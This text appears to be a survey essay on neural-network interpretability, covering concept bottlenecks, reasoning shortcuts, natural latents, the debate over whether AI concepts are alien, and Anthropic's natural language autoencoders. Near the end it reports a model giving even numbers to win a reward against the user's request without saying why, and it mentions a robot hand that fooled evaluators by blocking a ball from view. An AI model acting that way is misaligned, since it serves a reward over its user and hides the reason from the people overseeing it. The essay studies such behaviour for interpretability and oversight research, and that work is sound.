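Depth helps until the layers become too narrow, and that point depends on the model's size. Most of the benefit in Petty and colleagues' models came from the first few layers. The 64-layer model in the last row also had 7% fewer parameters than the model it was compared with, which may explain a little of its disadvantage.

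Petty and colleagues then tested whether depth helps models combine familiar elements in new ways, which is a closer test of concept use than perplexity. For example, a model might see "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence during training, then have to interpret it as the object. Deeper models generally did better, even when compared with shallower models that predicted text equally well, although Csordás and colleagues cite the study as evidence that depth does not help with such tasks. The returns from added depth shrank rapidly, and on three of the four tasks the benefit levelled off after two to six layers. Even the deepest models consistently failed when the structure of the sentence was new, such as when it had more nested clauses than any in training.

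These experiments support the idea that depth improves the use of concepts more than the idea that it adds concepts, because the words in the test had already appeared in every model's training. None of the experiments measured how many concepts a model represents. Petty and colleagues' models would suit such a measurement, since those in the same size class were trained on the same text and have representations with the same number of coordinates, regardless of the model's depth. Researchers could probe every layer for the categories in WordNet, with random categories as a control, and compare each model's best layer instead of its last.

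## Whether a network's concepts can be translated into human ones

A probe for WordNet's categories can find only categories that people put in WordNet. Those categories are more plausibly the network's own if the network cannot produce an output without them, and engineers can build networks with this constraint. For networks without it, they can ask whether a network's concepts at least translate into human ones.

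### Forcing predictions through listed concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) split an image classifier into two parts. The first part scores a photograph on each concept in a list, such as "has a red wing". The second part predicts the bird's species from those scores alone. A user who notices a wrong score can correct it and get a new prediction.

They tested this on photographs of 200 species, described by 112 yes-or-no concepts. An ordinary classifier identified the species correctly about 82% of the time. The bottleneck model did so about 76% of the time when its two parts were trained separately and about 80% when they were trained together, although both versions predicted the concepts about equally well. Training the parts together may have improved the scores for the concepts that matter most, but it also encourages leakage, in which the scores carry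 information beyond the concepts they are named after.

Suppose neither of two species has a red wing, and the first part gives "red wing" a score of 0.02 for one and 0.08 for the other. Both scores mean "no", but the second part can still tell the species apart by checking whether the score is above 0.05. The "red wing" score can therefore carry information about a difference in beaks or backgrounds. If a user corrects the score to 0, the prediction may change for a reason unrelated to wings.

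In symbols, let C be the true concept labels, Ĉ the scores and Y the species. There is leakage if

I(Ĉ; Y | C) > 0

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. The condition means that the scores still help to predict the species after we know the true labels. If the two species in the example are equally common, the "red wing" score leaks one bit.

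Training the parts separately removes the reward for leaking, but a network trained only on concepts may still give slightly different scores to different species. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the example, because each score could then carry only one bit. But 112 bits allow a huge number of combinations, and a network whose parts train together could use an odd combination as a code for a species.

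Leakage can improve accuracy because the list of concepts is usually incomplete. If two species differ only in their song, no list of visible traits will separate them, and a model that uses only the list loses some accuracy. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recover that accuracy openly. The second part of the model can use different rules for different images, so the same scores may lead to different answers. To keep this predictable, the model picks each rule from a fixed memory, and people can inspect every rule in it. The choice of rule still depends on the image in ways the list doesn't describe, so some information still bypasses the concepts, but people can at least see which rule the model picked.

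Even without leakage, a bottleneck makes the network use the human ontology at only one layer. The layers before it still have to get from pixels to "red wing", and they may use any concepts to do so.

### When several translations fit

Barbiero and colleagues also propose a general test of whether people can interpret a network. Let m be the function that the network computes, h a person's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the network's variables into the person's. The network is interpretable to that person if

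τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

for every input x. In other words, it makes no difference whether we run the network and translate its answer, or translate its input and work out the answer ourselves.

Checking this for every input is infeasible if the inputs are pixels, because an image of only 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. If the answer depends on just ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 cases to check. Barbiero and colleagues prove that reducing the number of cases in this way requires concepts that keep everything relevant to the answer, and a sound translation for each concept. A sound translation connects words that apply to the same objects, such as "red" and the Latin "rubrum".

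There can be more than one sound translation, and the names on the network's units may not fit any of them. In an example from the paper, a network has units with the Latin names "nulla" (zero) and "unum" (one), and an output called "par" (even). Shown the digit 0, it turns on "unum", leaves "nulla" off and outputs "par". This is correct if we swap the names' meanings, translating "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one", because zero is even. Anyone who trusted the names would conclude that the network classifies one as even.

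Without labels, a task may not determine which unit represents which concept. Suppose a network is given two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and is trained only to output whether they differ. It can represent zeros as "a" and ones as "b", or the reverse, and be equally accurate. A probe can expose this swap if someone has labelled the digits, and a single labelled digit would be enough. In a task that treats five concepts exactly alike, there are 5! = 120 ways to assign them to units, all with the same accuracy. Barbiero and colleagues call this problem by its established name, a reasoning shortcut.

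Labels don't remove every ambiguity, because two concepts can apply to the same examples. Rane and colleagues mention a classifier that applied the label "wolf" based on the snow in the background of its wolf photographs. On those photographs, "wolf" and "snow" are both good translations of the classifier's concept. The researchers trace the general problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point to a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and further pointing would not settle which, since the two are always found together.

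Quine's case is less worrying for networks than the wolf example. If two concepts apply to exactly the same possible inputs, choosing the wrong one will not lead to a wrong prediction about the network's output. The practical danger lies in concepts that differ only on rare inputs, such as a wolf on grass, because a test set may contain none of them.

An Othello board can be described in two ways, and autoencoders learn different dictionaries from the same language model. Both of these earlier cases raise the question of identifiability, which is whether the data single out one explanation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that neglecting this question helps explain why research on networks produces so many false discoveries. Their title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion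 in a dead salmon. The researchers had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if 1,000 units in a network have nothing to do with a concept, about 50 of them will still pass a test with a 5% error rate.

According to Méloux and colleagues, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. Hewitt and Liang's random word labels and the rotated units in Network Dissection are early examples of such alternatives. A proposed translation should be tested against another that fits the existing data about as well, using inputs on which the two disagree.

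### Natural latents

So far, a researcher has had to look for a translation and then test it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when we can know beforehand that one exists. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each observer makes these predictions using an internal variable called a latent, A for Alice and B for Bob. Alice wants a guarantee that A is a function of B, whichever latent Bob uses.

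Her latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation. Once we know A, neither part of the world tells us anything more about the other: P(x₁, x₂ | a) = P(x₁ | a) P(x₂ | a).
- Redundancy. Either part alone is enough to work out A: A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 tosses of the same bent coin. The coin's bias mediates between them, because once we know that it lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch gives no further information about the second. The bias is also nearly redundant, because either batch alone gives a good estimate of it. No finite batch reveals the bias exactly, so we have to round it. Coarser rounding makes the value easier to recover from one batch, but if we know only the rounded value, one batch gives more information about the other.

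The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's also mediates, then B determines A. In the exact case, the proof starts by fixing a value of B, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are then independent too. But these two are always equal, and independent variables can always be equal only if they never vary. So each value of B allows only one value of A.

Conversely, only natural latents come with the guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because once either variable is known, it provides no further information about the other. A latent that Alice can recover from either choice must be redundant. If both observers have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

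Small violations of the conditions do limited damage. If Bob's latent mediates to within ε_med bits, and either part of the world determines Alice's to within ε_red bits, then the uncertainty about A that remains once we know B is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for the coin. They let B be the bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and A be the side that came up more often in the first batch. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second batch unless the coin is close to fair. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about A is 0.058 bits. The bias mediates exactly, so the bound is 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits, compared with a full bit if we knew nothing about A.

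In this example, A is redundant but not natural. Knowing only that heads won doesn't make the batches independent, because a coin that gave 990 heads in one batch will probably give about as many in the next, and one that gave 510 will not. The proof requires only that one latent be redundant and the other mediate, so to show that a human concept is a function of a network's latent, we need only show that the concept is redundant and that the network's latent mediates.

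### What to check in a real network

Suppose we apply the theorem to the concept "dog" and an image model, with the left and right halves of a photograph as X₁ and X₂. The concept is redundant only if each half reveals whether there is a dog, which is true of a close-up but not of a photograph with a small dog in one corner. "Dog" also fails to mediate between the halves, because they share other information, such as the dog's colour and the lighting. The failure to mediate doesn't matter if we only want to find "dog" in the network, but it rules out a guarantee in the other direction.

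The network must also make the same predictions as people do about the two halves of an input, but an ordinary classifier doesn't predict one half of an image from the other. A language model is a more natural candidate because it predicts one part of a text from another, though nobody can write down the probabilities that people would give. We also need to identify something in the network that mediates between the two parts, meaning that they are independent given its value. Testing for independence given thousands of activations is very difficult.

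The guarantee can be useless if the parts are chosen badly. Wentworth and Lorell point out that their bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so it is poor when each of 1,000 die rolls counts as a separate part. Grouping the rolls into two parts, the first 500 and the last 500, gives a much better bound.

The error also has to be small compared with the uncertainty about the concept itself, so rare concepts need much tighter bounds than common ones. If a concept is present in one input out of 100, the uncertainty about it is only 0.08 bits to begin with, and a network that has no information about the concept would satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits.

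Even a perfect guarantee is weaker than a match by the earlier tests. It means that B contains enough information to determine A, but the function from B to A can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, Bob's latent could be a complete copy of the left half of the photograph, and finding "dog" in that copy is no easier than finding it in the original pixels. The theorem doesn't imply that a linear probe will succeed, that the network uses the concept, or that the concept gets easier to read in deeper layers.

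Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect more than a copy. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. A system that must pass its information through a narrow channel somewhere should therefore tend to represent natural latents. The argument is informal and depends on how narrow the channel is.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem grew out of a broader idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has championed. According to this hypothesis, many different systems that learn about the same world will form roughly the same concepts, because the structure of the world favours them. If so, most human concepts should have a fairly short translation into the internal terms of a powerful AI.

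Wentworth and Lorell cite three observations in favour of the view that a network's concepts can be translated into human ones. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the candidate meanings before they hear it. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Researchers can often combine parts of separately trained networks, which suggests that the networks have similar representations. Each observation has another possible explanation. Babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who coined the words. Researchers find recognisable concepts in networks partly because those are the ones they look for. Networks that combine well usually have similar designs and training data.

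The best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He has written that an AI's thoughts will be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, guesses that this one difference accounts for most of their disagreement about the future of AI, and works out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right.

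In the extreme case, a human concept would have no faithful translation, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. An instruction using that concept could then never mean the same thing to the AI as it does to us. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fell under its own version of "human", which might not include us. Interpretability researchers would find only weak correlations that break down in new situations, and better tools would not fix this. Wentworth calls this version oversimplified. In a more realistic version, a translation exists but is so long that specifying it takes enormous precision. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

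In his reply to the post, Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim than "utterly alien" suggests. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of the electron in an AI. He expects a worse match for concepts about actions, and the worst for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One example is "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no such category. He considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective. He also guesses that more of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably aim an AI at any chosen goal, even one it can represent. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect training to do this either.

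Another commenter objects that an AI that predicts human behaviour will need some representation of human values, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict what they do. Researchers could then look for that representation, though the AI need not share the values it represents.

Most existing tests cannot settle this dispute because they looked for concepts such as dogs, lamps, districts and occupations, which both sides expect networks to match well. The Othello network is a small exception because its concepts "mine" and "yours" depend on whose turn it is. Yudkowsky predicts this kind of difference, but whose turn it is was the only extra fact needed to translate them. A better test would look for reflective concepts directly, for instance by checking whether a model has a representation of "easy to understand" that matches what is easy for humans rather than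 for the model.

### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues argue for settling concepts before values, without assuming that concepts converge. In one of their examples, a young child who has no concept of volume thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one. The child and an adult may struggle to agree on a fair share, even if both want to be fair.

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) formalize the argument using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. In their example, Alice wants coffee from a bakery inside a closed courtyard. She could reach it through an unlocked building, but she thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

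Let T describe what Alice's actions would really lead to, and T̃ what she thinks they would lead to. If the observer ignores the difference, the resulting loss in performance can be as large as

γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the future counts. The first factor is 90 R_max if γ is 0.9 and 9,900 R_max if it is 0.99. This is a worst case, and most misunderstandings will cost far less, but it shows that small errors about someone's concepts can matter a great deal when plans are long.

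They then simulated walkers in three mazes with shortcuts through some of the blocks. A walker who didn't know about the shortcuts could reach her favourite goal in only one of the three. A program that inferred only her preferences confidently picked the wrong goal as her favourite, while one that also inferred whether she knew about the shortcuts picked the right one. When she did know about them, the two programs did equally well. A hundred people who watched the same routes reasoned much more like the second program.

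However, the successful program's concepts differed from the walker's. It represented the shortcuts and could also represent the point of view of someone who didn't know about them. So the experiment supports a weaker requirement than a common ontology. An AI may have concepts that people lack, as long as it can work out how the world looks in human concepts.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes this weaker requirement precise. It treats a person's ontology as a function that gives every course of events a strength for each feature the person cares about, and the person's approval as a weighted sum of those strengths. People can misjudge the features, as when evaluators praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball that it was only blocking from view. An AI needs to know what such evaluators thought they saw in order to learn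 what they want.

Nobody can write down a person's full list of features. Lang and Forré prove that a richer set can stand in for it if a linear translation from the richer features to the person's also agrees with the person's beliefs about what they observe. Recovering the person's values from feedback further requires, roughly, that the beliefs the richer set assigns to the available observations cover all the feature combinations that can occur. They compare the translation to a sparse autoencoder and suggest building the richer set from a large pretrained model. The work is theoretical and leaves open whether any real model's features satisfy these conditions.

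### New words for machine concepts

If a network has a useful concept that no human word covers, a translation into existing words will be either long or inaccurate. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes creating new words instead, some for machine concepts that people need to learn and others for human concepts that people want to teach to machines.

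They tried the second kind on a language model by adding a new word to its vocabulary and training only the vector for that word. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. They think a good new word should be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to express something precise.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests that natural latents are the concepts worth naming. If two parties attach words to natural latents, a translation is certain to exist, but they still have to work out which word goes with which latent. Inventing new words doesn't solve this matching problem. A vector trained to produce short answers might stand for "brief", "impatient" or "written on a phone", and several of these could fit all the training examples. People learning a machine's word have the same difficulty, as did the grandmasters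 who studied AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts. The words for length and variety were easy cases because their users already understood what each word was supposed to do.

### Reading activations as free text

A more recent approach does not need a list of concepts. *LatentQA*, for example, presents a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Its training relies on examples that pair activations with descriptions, and researchers can produce them only where they already have some idea of what the activations contain.

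Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this at the AI company Anthropic. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h from one layer and writes a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to produce the original vector. Both train to reduce the error

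‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with ordinary language in place of the dictionary. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, presents this as the main attraction, since sparse autoencoders give results that only trained researchers can interpret.

The reconstructor used the texts to recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered this figure only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code that the two copies invented. This is some evidence against the most extreme claim about alien concepts, at least for the single layer examined in each model.

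This evidence is limited because a good summary of the text the model has just read may be enough for the reconstructor to regenerate much of the activation, whether or not the summary describes the concepts the model uses. The activations depend on that text, and the reconstructor is a copy of the same model. Before the main training, both copies were also trained on summaries written by another language model, which steered them towards topics that people would mention. The missing 20–40% could also include the concepts that are hard to put into words.

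Editing the texts gives more direct evidence. When a Claude model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it normally chose "rabbit" as the rhyme. The text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time.

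In another test, the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random change. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than just making certain words more likely.

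The texts are often wrong about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about general themes were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby words were more reliable than those that appeared once. A substantial share of the statements were false, and that share did not fall during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these statements against the passage, but nobody has an equally direct way to check statements about what the model expects or intends.

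They therefore use the texts mainly as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the texts repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms, broken down into parts that people can understand. The team now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey argues that the less a model writes out, the more urgent it is to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect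 its activations directly. Investigations of unwanted behaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Free text can suggest what that was, but such statements are the hardest to check.
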